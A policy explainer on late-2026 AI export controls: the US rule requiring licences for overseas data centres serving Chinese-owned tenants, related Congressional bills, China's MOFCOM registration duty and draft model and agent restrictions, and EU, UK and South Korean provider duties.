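The rule took effect before the public could comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send comments, and BIS can still change the rule.

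### How much computing is "significant"?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The number of H200s needed to reach the threshold is

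12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

This is small beside the clusters in Biden's 2023 order. In 8-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second, about one sixty-seventh of the order's 10^20. Suppose a tenant rents exactly that much and gets 40 per cent of the theoretical speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1.5 × 10^18) ≈ 1.7 × 10^8 seconds,

or a little over five years.

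Smaller training runs are practical, though. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training that model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have about the same TPP as H200s. On 758 chips, that would take roughly 3,700 hours, or five months, so a Chinese developer just below the threshold could still train a similar model. BIS also wants to control the running of advanced models, and several hundred chips can serve many users.

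An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's chips between "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies link all their sites this way to keep the service running when one fails, so they may have to add up Chinese customers' use across several countries. The firm advises them to consider separating the machines that serve those customers from the rest, and thinks the threshold and the counting method are worth raising in public comments.

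### What an operator has to find out

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on customers. They must look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. Whether a licence is required depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, so a Chinese fund that owns a tenth of a Singaporean company would not normally trigger the requirement. The operator still has to identify the fund and work out whether it controls the company.

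The operator needs to know where the customer's management is based, who owns its parent companies, and whether it will use the chips itself or resell them. A certificate of incorporation is not enough to establish this. The rule covers indirect access, so it also applies to a Japanese reseller with a large client in Shenzhen. The operator also has to measure how much computing power each of these customers gets, since a contract that needs no licence at 500 chips may need one at 800.

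It can be hard to tell where a company is headquartered. A start-up may move its registered office and chief executive from Hangzhou to Singapore while most of its engineers stay behind. The company would still be Chinese if the test were where the work happens, but perhaps not if it were where the board meets. An operator that guesses wrong may lose its supply of chips, so it has a strong incentive to turn such customers away.

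The operator cannot protect itself by not asking, just as it could not have under the 2024 proposal for cloud companies. But the November rule is much easier to carry out, because it matters only for large foreign accounts, while the proposal would have applied to all of them.

### A Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia

Take a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor with 3,000 H200 chips. Since June 2026 it has rented 1,000 of them to a software company registered in Kuala Lumpur, which uses them to train and run language models. A group in Shenzhen owns all of the software company's shares.

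The tenant is Malaysian on paper, but its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Its computing comes to

1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP,

which is above the threshold. The service began before the rule, so the operator has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it must stop providing the service at that level or "face future export restrictions".

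The wording suggests that BIS would punish the operator mainly by restricting its next order of chips. That is a serious threat to a business whose machines go out of date in a few years, but a weaker one to an owner who plans to sell the business.

Small changes to the facts can alter the answer:

| Change | Does the operator need a licence to serve the tenant? |
|---|---|
| The tenant cuts its use to 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP | No |
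| It cuts its use to 700 chips and takes 300 more at a linked site in Thailand | Yes, because the two sites count together |
| It uses all 1,000 chips only to recommend products to shoppers | No, because of the exemption |
| The Shenzhen group rents through a Japanese reseller | Yes, if the operator knows where the computing is going |
| A Japanese company buys the tenant and uses the chips for its own business | No |

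If the operator has a second Chinese tenant with 500 chips, it would be wise to add the two together until BIS says otherwise.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to the Johor operator, even if the operator has no Chinese tenants. Malaysia is one of five countries, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up elsewhere. BIS can add more countries.

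An American cloud company in Malaysia is exempt from the licence requirement for that country if its supplier files reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. Transfers of chips within Malaysia also require reports. The exemption covers only the destination, so the company would still need a licence under the data-centre rule to rent 1,000 chips to the same Chinese-owned tenant.

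This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local ones in Malaysia. Officials understandably trust a company they can subpoena, but a Malaysian operator may have the same customers and run the same checks.

Malaysia has told its data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and analysts quoted in the article fear that tighter scrutiny will slow the industry. The Malaysian government has reason to cooperate, because the US Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department may restrict imports from those countries or lower their standing in the export control system.

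The effects started quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

### The dispute over the rule

Even the government was divided over the rule. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, normally drafts its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of standing in the way of action on Megaspeed and chip exports. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". McGuire inferred this from an unusual press release, but it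 fits what Bessent was saying at the time. Resistance at Commerce would matter for the rule's future, because BIS has to process the licences.

The argument for the rule is that it treats buying and renting chips alike. If a Chinese company may not own 1,000 chips in Johor, it makes little sense to let the company use them remotely from Shenzhen. Before the rule came out, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for looser controls because he thought American companies competing abroad would help push back Chinese rivals. His argument has some merit, since a customer that can't get American chips will eventually look for others.

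Nanos and colleagues offer evidence for the licence requirement in the five countries. They estimate that several hundred thousand restricted Nvidia chips, which together would draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, ended up in China. China's trade statistics show server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan reports. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it first ships them to, so the gap probably reflects servers that reached China through other countries.

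Some of those would be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that fits AI servers. The figures don't show which shipments were illegal, but they are a good reason for BIS to check chips before they leave for Malaysia.

The new rule's treatment of the past is harder to defend. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS's older cloud-computing opinions let data centres offer remote access even to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. Yet the new rule makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese users. Operators that relied on BIS's published advice should not have to worry about being penalised for it.

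The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. The Johor tenant could probably rent its 1,000 chips in Virginia without a BIS licence, as long as it avoided military and weapons work. Officials may be less worried about chips on American soil, because nobody can quietly ship them to China and the police can reach them. But a Chinese developer needs the computing power, wherever the chips are. In January 2024 Commerce proposed identity checks that would have covered this customer, but it never finalized them.

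### Bills before Congress

Several bills would fill parts of these gaps.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283 | Bill Huizenga, Republican | The government would identify foreign actors that extract abilities from closed American models, and could sanction them | A House committee approved it in April 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler, Republican | BIS could require licences for remote use of controlled items | The House passed it in January 2026; not yet law |
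| Cloud Security Act | Josh Gottheimer, Democrat, and John Moolenaar, Republican | Cloud providers could report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | None named; the company circulated it | Government could ask a court to block a dangerous model | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic promised changes |

H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed unanimously, targets distillation. It makes the government responsible for identifying offenders and does not affect honest foreign customers. Supporters see distillation as theft of American research. A sanction would make it expensive for a company such as Alibaba, which does business worldwide, while a ban on individual accounts costs such a company very little.

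It is hard to prove who was responsible for the queries. Anthropic found requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi in a network that it attributed mainly to Alibaba, so officials could punish one company for another's queries. China has also threatened countermeasures. These are reasons to demand good evidence and to concentrate on fraud, as Fedasiuk recommends. They don't justify leaving the whole matter to developers, who can close accounts but can't impose sanctions.

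The Remote Access Security Act passed the House by 369 votes to 22, but Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending in early December. It would let BIS regulate the use of a controlled item over a network, where today the agency has to identify a shipment or transfer. That power would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and could extend to the Chinese company renting chips in Virginia. The bill would not itself require anyone to check customers.

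Defenders of the bill can fairly say that Congress should decide such a large question, rather than leaving BIS to stretch a law about shipments. The objection is that the power would be broad. Every answer from an American model comes from controlled chips, so a future official might use the law to restrict API access in general, which Lutnick tried to do in June without it. BIS removed closed model weights from its control list in November, but it could put them back. Congress could reduce the risk by writing a computing threshold into the bill or exempting ordinary API use.

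The Cloud Security Act's reporting provision is much milder because it permits reports without requiring them, so a cloud company could stay silent to keep a profitable client. The permission is still useful to a provider that worries about being sued for breach of confidence. The bipartisan antitrust proposal from July would similarly reassure developers that want to share information about distillation.

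Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI safety bill already before Congress. They have a point about timing, because by the time officials can prove a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it.

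Anthropic's experience in June is the best argument on the other side. Lutnick cut off everyone's access to two models without publishing his evidence, and a judge would at least have asked to see it. A lower standard of proof and a quick hearing might together answer both concerns. The draft would also override some state laws, which could affect the incident reports in California and New York. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The disputed parts concern testing and blocking models, not who buys access to them.

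### What the House committees recommended

The November 2026 report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China makes recommendations under five headings. Two of these, "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", concern the companies that Chinese developers draw on and have similar aims to the antitrust proposal and H.R. 8283. Another, on durable rules and work with allies, concerns a problem that has already arisen with the November chip rule in Southeast Asia. The recommendations are not binding until Congress or an agency acts on them.

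The other two headings, "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running", concern American use of Chinese models. The committees found that many American companies use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. American companies may therefore come under pressure to disclose which foreign models they use before AI developers are required to report their foreign users.

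The committees compare these models to Huawei's network equipment. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is imperfect because Beijing cannot switch off a model that an American company has downloaded to its own servers. The committees' better argument is that people adapt and rename downloaded models, so a buyer may not know which model a product uses, and ordinary tests may miss a flaw.

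They also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. A laboratory that buys this data from a vendor does not need an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, so checks on API customers would not stop the sale.

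## What must Chinese developers register before their models go abroad?

Since 16 October 2026, a Chinese developer has had to register with China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) before it sells certain AI technology to a foreign buyer, licenses it for use abroad, or a foreign company takes control of it. The developer files the details and does not have to wait for consent. The requirement does not cover API access, so if the software company in Jakarta switched from an American model to a Chinese one through an API, the Chinese developer would not have to register.

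MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology imposed the registration duty in Announcement No. 48. In the same announcement, they proposed banning or requiring licences for exports of 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of the largest models. They took comments on the proposal until 15 November and appear not to have published a final version by early December. The registration duty lasts until the final version takes effect.

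### The rules before October 2026

China's best-known AI rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Every provider must keep banned political content out of its answers, and a provider whose service could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. A company that offers its chatbot only outside mainland China has none of these duties. If it also runs a service in mainland China, any filing concerns that service and not its foreign customers.

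Exports of technology come under an older system, based on a catalogue that the two ministries keep and that was first issued in 2001. The catalogue has a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones, according to CSET's English translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Companies may freely export other technologies but still have to register the contract, as the commerce ministry explained in its answers to questions in *商务部新闻发言人就调整《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》应询答记者问* (2025), carried by the solar-industry site Solarbe.

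The State Council's regulations on technology trade set out how officials review applications, which CSET notes the catalogue does not explain. An exporter of restricted technology applies to MOFCOM, which has 30 working days to decide together with the science ministry. If they approve, the exporter receives a letter of intent, which it needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. After both sides sign the contract, the exporter submits it to MOFCOM, which has another 15 working days to issue the licence. The contract does not take effect until the exporter receives the licence.

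In August 2020 the ministries added personalised recommendation algorithms and some speech technology to the restricted list. The US government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the new entry gave the Chinese government a say over any sale that included the app's algorithm. But the catalogue did not restrict language models by size, and the July 2025 revision added a battery technology without changing the AI entries. A developer that licensed a large model's weights to a foreign company that year would usually have had only to register the contract.

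### Manus and the talks of mid-2026

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Under those rules, it was able to move its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, according to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

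According to 荣, the case pushed the new controls forward. Beijing stopped the sale, but by then the people who had built the product had been in Singapore for months. A requirement to register the move beforehand would have let officials object earlier.

By early summer, officials were also considering restricting foreigners' access to Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July, describes meetings over the previous month between MOFCOM, the planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu). They discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and more open, including unreleased ones. Officials talked about making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, one source said, and about restricting who could invest in Chinese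 AI start-ups.

Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), which follows a Financial Times report, reported that training data and chip designs were also under discussion.

Reuters could not learn how the restrictions might work, but it pointed to a roundtable in May where Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers would make a simple filing for basic tools and go through a security review for more advanced technology. They would either withhold the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keep them inside China.

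The October draft turned out much milder than that. It exempts API access and makes open release easy, even for very large models. It does have tiers, but the top one depends mainly on what data went into a model or what an agent is for, not on how capable a general model is. Lobbying may explain this. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, quotes two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft. They said officials had changed the technical thresholds over several months and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions. An account close to the government has reason to present the process that way, but the mild draft is consistent with what the lawyers described.

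### What a company has to register

The duty applies to the technologies in the announcement's annex, which are the same ones that the ministries propose to ban or restrict. MOFCOM lists four situations in which the exporter must register:

- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- it licenses technology from inside China for use abroad;
- the owner of technology in China, or whoever actually controls it, becomes a foreign entity;
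- MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other case, "by notice" or similar means.

The exporter registers through the ministry's online system for technology trade. It gives basic information about itself, along with the recipient, destination, use and expected value. It can put several technologies on one form if it sends them to the same recipient at once, but otherwise it generally fills in a separate form for each. It must also register any transfer that started before 16 October but was unfinished on that date, even though it signed the deal under the old rules.

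The older contract registration usually came after signing, whereas the new filing has to come before the export. The new requirement also applies to deals that few people would call technology exports. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), expected it to affect cross-border investments, intellectual property transactions and corporate deals. For example, if an American fund buys 60 per cent of the shares in a Chinese start-up that owns a listed technology, the start-up has to register because its actual controller has become foreign, even if its engineers stay in Hangzhou and no files cross the border.

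If this duty had existed in 2025, it might have applied to Manus as soon as its technology passed to a Singaporean owner, months before Meta's offer. Manus had not trained its own frontier model, so the tests for large models would not have covered it, and the duty would have applied only if the entries for agents, described below, did.

The fourth situation gives MOFCOM broad discretion. The announcement does not require the notice to be public or to cover more than one company, so the ministry could apparently tell a single developer to register something that its competitors do not have to register. It could even demand details of API sales this way, although it currently does not consider them technology exports.

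The form is a fairly weak customer check. Exporters must name the recipient and the intended use, but the announcement does not require them to verify either, look for hidden owners, or identify the recipient's own customers. Its main text also sets no penalty for failing to register. The consequences would be heavier once the restricted list became final, because the technology regulations allow fines of up to five times the illegal income for exporting restricted technology without a licence.

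### Which models the draft would restrict

The draft has three tests for the core technology of large models, and 荣 reports from the annex that meeting any one is enough. A model qualifies if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters (mostly weights), or its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

It matters a great deal that these are alternatives. Many large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token. This keeps training compute low for a model of a given size. A common estimate of training compute is

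6 × (parameters used per token) × (tokens of training data).

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

about one thirtieth of the threshold. If DeepSeek had made the model three times as large in every part and used the same data, training would have taken about 10^25 operations, which is still only a tenth of the threshold. But the larger model would have just over 2 trillion parameters, so the draft would restrict it. If a model had to meet all three tests, the draft would miss a model like this one.

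According to 荣, three Chinese models already exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, below the threshold, but ranks in the global top ten. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and of versions of the Kimi and Qwen models are already public, so the draft should make little difference to them. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not rely on that exemption.

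The CCTV-linked account praised the numerical tests because companies would no longer have to guess what regulators wanted. That is true of operations and parameters, which a developer can count, but much less true of the ranking. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the relevant rankings concern performance, use or efficiency, and that the draft does not identify which ones qualify. A model can be third on a programming test and fortieth on a general one. Its rank can also change while the developer is negotiating a sale, since a few strong releases from American companies could push an unaltered model out of the top ten. The ministries could fix this by naming the rankings and the date on which a model's place counts.

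The draft also sets two tests based on training data. It would ban exports of large models that provide services and were trained on China's "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". Under the 2021 Data Security Law, core data bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are a wider class whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. These tests don't depend on the model's size, so a small model trained on a regional power grid's operating records could need a licence if officials class those records as important, while a much larger chatbot trained on public web pages would not.

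This test will be hard to enforce from outside. Officials can look up a model's parameter count but will mostly have to ask the developer what the model was trained on. A developer that bought some of the data from vendors may not fully know either.

### Agents, hacking tools and computing clusters

An agent can be restricted without any large model of its developer's own behind it. 荣 describes three abilities, any one of which brings an agent's technology onto the restricted list:

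| Ability | Threshold in the draft |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in the breakdown and 90 per cent success on the steps |
| Teamwork | Runs at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent needs, with 85 per cent consistency |
| Tools | Can use at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 per cent of the time, and succeeds 90 per cent of the time when combining three or more |

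Rong suggests that workplace agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could meet these thresholds if the companies transferred them abroad or installed them there. The percentages will be difficult to apply, because an agent that succeeds on 95 per cent of easy steps may succeed on only half of the hard ones. A developer that wanted to stay off the list would therefore have an incentive to report results from the harder test.

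A separate test covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. An agent must meet every criterion to fall under it, including beating 90 per cent of people on a standard game benchmark. The test is aimed at military uses but may also cover the software that controls video-game opponents. A high-performing agent built only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work moves from the restricted list to the banned one.

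The draft is least settled on hacking tools. According to 新华网's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the proposal would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and would restrict technology that helps to find software vulnerabilities. A good general-purpose model can both write malicious code and find vulnerabilities. If officials apply the ban to such models, their developers could not publish the weights, since nobody can get a licence for a banned technology. If the ban covers only specialised tools, a developer could still openly release a model that builds complete exploits, like the Zhipu model that alarmed the House committees. The narrower reading seems more likely, because the ministry put so much effort into protecting open releases. Under that reading, the rule would not cover the most widely available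 hacking ability, although officials justify it partly by the danger of hacking.

The draft also covers some technology for building computing power. 荣 concludes that a Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete computing centre with more than 10,000 AI chips to a buyer in the Middle East or South-East Asia, or to transfer the source code that manages a cluster of that size. The draft also lists designs for advanced chips, but companies could still sell the finished chips abroad.

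### What stays outside

MOFCOM's central test is whether restricted technology leaves China. When a foreign customer queries a server in China and gets an answer, the technology stays in China. The ministry's spokesperson therefore said that technology export management does not cover API access, apps, websites or software as a service (programs that customers use over the internet), 新华网 reports. BIS reasoned similarly in its cloud-computing opinions.

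The spokesperson also exempted lightweight deployment on a customer's own device, such as a compressed model in a phone or a car. Installing a full restricted model abroad, however, counts as an export. The ministry has not said how large a compressed model can be and still count as lightweight, which will matter more as phones get better chips.

These exemptions are for restricted models. The spokesperson did not explicitly extend them to a model on the banned list, such as one trained on core data. By the ministry's test, API access to that model would not move technology abroad either. But its answers might leak some of the core data, so a cautious developer would ask before offering it to foreigners.

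Some exports would count as technology exports but receive an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as "file and export" with almost no wait. They include:

- open-source releases of AI technology;
- Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, if they build and run the centres themselves;
- manufacturing chips at foreign factories;
- joint research that uses foreign resources;
- work on international standards.

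An automatic licence is closer to a notification duty than to an ordinary licence, because officials learn about the export but do not normally stop it.

The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that this exclusion applies to models developers have already released openly, and that future open releases can get automatic licences. Anyone abroad may therefore keep using and copying Kimi K3's published weights, but Moonshot would have to file before publishing the weights of a larger successor.

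### One model, three customers

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a closed language model with 1 trillion parameters, trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and used no core or important data. The model is below the parameter threshold but above the training compute threshold, so it is on the draft's restricted list. The registration duty already applies to it.

The Jakarta company buys API access, and the developer answers its requests from servers in Hangzhou. The developer doesn't have to register anything now and wouldn't need a licence later. It also doesn't have to tell MOFCOM who the customer is or how much the customer uses the API.

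As business in Indonesia grows, the developer puts a copy of the model on its own servers in Singapore to answer faster. The weights have now left China, which under the draft is a technology export with an automatic licence. It is less clear whether the developer must register under the present rules. It has not sold the model, licensed it to anyone or changed owners, so none of the first three situations seems to apply. But if a separate Singaporean subsidiary runs the servers, the parent has probably licensed the technology for use abroad and should register.

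Next, a cloud company in Abu Dhabi offers $40 million to install the weights in its own data centre for two years and sell access to its own customers. This is plainly a licence for use abroad. The developer must register before it sends the file, and the main entries would look something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exporter | The Hangzhou developer and its basic details |
| Recipient | The cloud company in Abu Dhabi |
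| Destination | United Arab Emirates |
| Technology and use | The model's weights, for a commercial cloud service |
| Expected value | $40 million |

The developer can then go ahead. If the draft had become final unchanged, the developer would need an ordinary licence, because the Abu Dhabi company owns the servers. It would have to apply before starting serious negotiations, and the two official reviews could take up to 45 working days. The ministries could also refuse the licence. They might not learn who ultimately used the model, because the announcement's list of items does not include the cloud company's customers.

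A year later the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. It apparently has to register first, judging by what DeepSeek and MiniMax did in October. An open licence allows people abroad to use the technology, so it fits the second situation on MOFCOM's list. The form suits it badly, because the developer cannot name the recipients and the expected value may be zero. Under the draft, the developer would get an automatic licence. Once the weights are public, the Abu Dhabi company can download them too.

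| What the developer does | Duty in force | If the draft became final unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sells API access from China | None | None |
| Runs the model on its own servers in Singapore | Unclear; registration if a separate company receives rights | Automatic licence |
| Licenses the weights to Abu Dhabi | Registration before the transfer | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights | Apparently registration first | Automatic licence |
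| Sends someone a copy of the published weights | None | None |

The developer could therefore avoid the ordinary licence by publishing the weights first and then charging the Abu Dhabi company to install them. It would give up the chance to sell exclusive access, and it would still need permission to hand over any restricted training methods it had not published. This could suit a company that earns its money from support and hosting, so the draft may lead some Chinese developers to release their models openly.

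### The first registrations

On 22 October, six days after the announcement, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration procedure and completed their open release and licensing for use abroad. The Chinese sentence does not suggest that the ministry granted a right, which fits a procedure that does not require consent. News outlets, however, described the registration as an approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the report as saying that the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights".

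Stan notes that neither company had replied to Reuters' request for comment, so the only source for the news is an account with ties to the state. It is unclear which models the companies registered or what they entered as the recipient of an open release. If the report is right, the procedure can take less than a week, at least for two famous companies whose success the government would have wanted to publicise. A small developer with a buyer in a sensitive country might have a different experience.

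People abroad had been using DeepSeek's models since long before October, so the registrations did not open foreign markets to it. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, explains that the draft rules separate letting people use an AI service from transferring, licensing or deploying the underlying technology abroad. For licences and open releases, the change is that MOFCOM is now told beforehand.

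### What officials say the rules are for

Officials have security reasons for requiring registration, but they also want to gauge demand for these exports, which is the purpose 玉渊谭天 gives. For instance, if almost every filing concerns an open release, officials will know that an ordinary licence would affect few companies.

The ministry calls the revision routine, and Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times attribute it to China's shift from importing most of its advanced technology to exporting some as well. Officials began work on the draft in the first half of the year, which suggests that it was not simply a reply to the American agencies' accusations about distillation in September. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator quoted by China Money Network, still read it as a sign that the trade truce between the two countries was fragile, and warned that Washington might soon retaliate.

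玉渊谭天 also argues that the United States sorts countries into friends and rivals, while China's draft regulates the act of exporting by objective tests. The AI Diffusion rule did rank countries, and the Chinese thresholds are the same for every destination. But exporters are asked for the destination on the form, and officials can consider it when deciding on an ordinary licence. The spokesperson also promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. A country's relations with Beijing may therefore still affect what its companies can get, though less visibly than under a published list.

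Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura gave Reuters a more commercial explanation, according to EconoTimes. He thinks Beijing prefers to keep intellectual property and research in China while selling access and operations abroad. The exemptions support this view. A Chinese company gets an automatic licence to build its own data centre in Malaysia, but needs an ordinary licence to sell one of the same size to a Malaysian buyer. Open release is the exception, because it gives the technology to everyone. Officials apparently think foreign developers' reliance on Chinese models is worth that loss.

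### Models on other people's servers

Researchers at major Chinese laboratories were seeking guidance on whether the rules cover training or running a model abroad on servers that a foreign company owns, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. The ministry allows automatic licences for a company's own cloud abroad and requires an ordinary licence for selling a model to a foreign cloud company. Renting foreign servers, which is how many Chinese developers get advanced chips, falls between these two cases.

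Suppose the Hangzhou developer rents 700 chips in Johor from a Malaysian company and runs its model there. The developer holds the only passwords and sells all the access itself. The Malaysian company has no right to use the model, so the arrangement looks like the developer's own cloud. But the weights are on a foreign company's machines, and a dishonest technician might copy them. The ministry offered automatic licences where the risk is "relatively controllable", and it could reasonably require encryption or limits on who may enter the building before granting them for rented servers.

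The controls are even harder to apply to training abroad. If the developer trains a new model from scratch in Johor, the weights are created outside China, so only the training code, the data and the engineers' knowledge cross the border. The code may be restricted technology if it is meant for a model above one of the thresholds, but nobody can rank the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. A strict reading of the rules would require the developer to seek permission at the planning stage, while a loose one would let companies avoid the controls by training abroad, much as Manus avoided scrutiny for a while by moving to Singapore.

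Above the November threshold, the Johor data centre needs a licence from BIS to serve a Chinese-owned tenant. If MOFCOM also requires an ordinary licence for rented servers, the arrangement will need both governments' permission, and either could end it. The two lawyers who had discussed the draft with officials told 玉渊谭天 that companies now mostly wanted clearer operating instructions. Until those instructions arrive, a developer with a model near the thresholds can ask MOFCOM before moving it, or keep the weights in China and serve its customers abroad more slowly.

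## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea ask of providers?

The European Union and South Korea mostly impose duties on developers that serve customers in their territory. An American or Chinese developer that sells access to a frontier model there has to tell the authorities about the model, and may have to appoint a local representative, but it doesn't have to tell them who its customers are. The United Kingdom still appears to have no law on frontier models and relies on voluntary cooperation from developers.

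| | European Union | South Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Act | AI Basic Act | None specific to frontier models |
| Training compute that triggers extra duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | None |
| Local representative | Most foreign providers | Large foreign companies with no office in the country | None |
| Maximum fine for a provider | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about $20,000 | None |
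| General duty to identify customers | None | None | None |

All three also impose export controls on their own companies, but these cover an ordinary language model only in unusual cases.

### Whom the AI Act covers abroad

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on "providers", meaning companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and market it under their own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

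The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market when people in the EU can first get it through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app. A developer in San Francisco whose model answers prompts from Lisbon through an API therefore has duties under EU rules, even though BIS would not count those answers as an export of the model.

Resale through another country can also bring a developer under the Act. Suppose the software company in Jakarta builds an American model into an accounting program and sells the program in Portugal. The law firm Freshfields explains that if nobody had offered the model in the EU before, the American developer would generally become its provider there. If the developer had clearly excluded that use, the Jakarta company would become the provider instead. The American developer therefore has a reason to ask where its customers will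 sell, or to write an exclusion into its contracts. Asking about a customer's market, rather than its identity, is the closest the Act comes to a customer check.

The Act does not cover models that European developers offer only outside the EU, because those models are not placed on the EU market. A Paris developer that offered a model only to customers in Indonesia, for example, would have no duties to the Commission for that model.

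### Notification and the local representative

Every provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation for the authorities and tell companies that build products on the model what it can do and how to use it safely. Developers of less powerful open-weight models may be exempt from these two additional duties. The duty to inform customers doesn't require providers to collect information about them, as a KYC check would.

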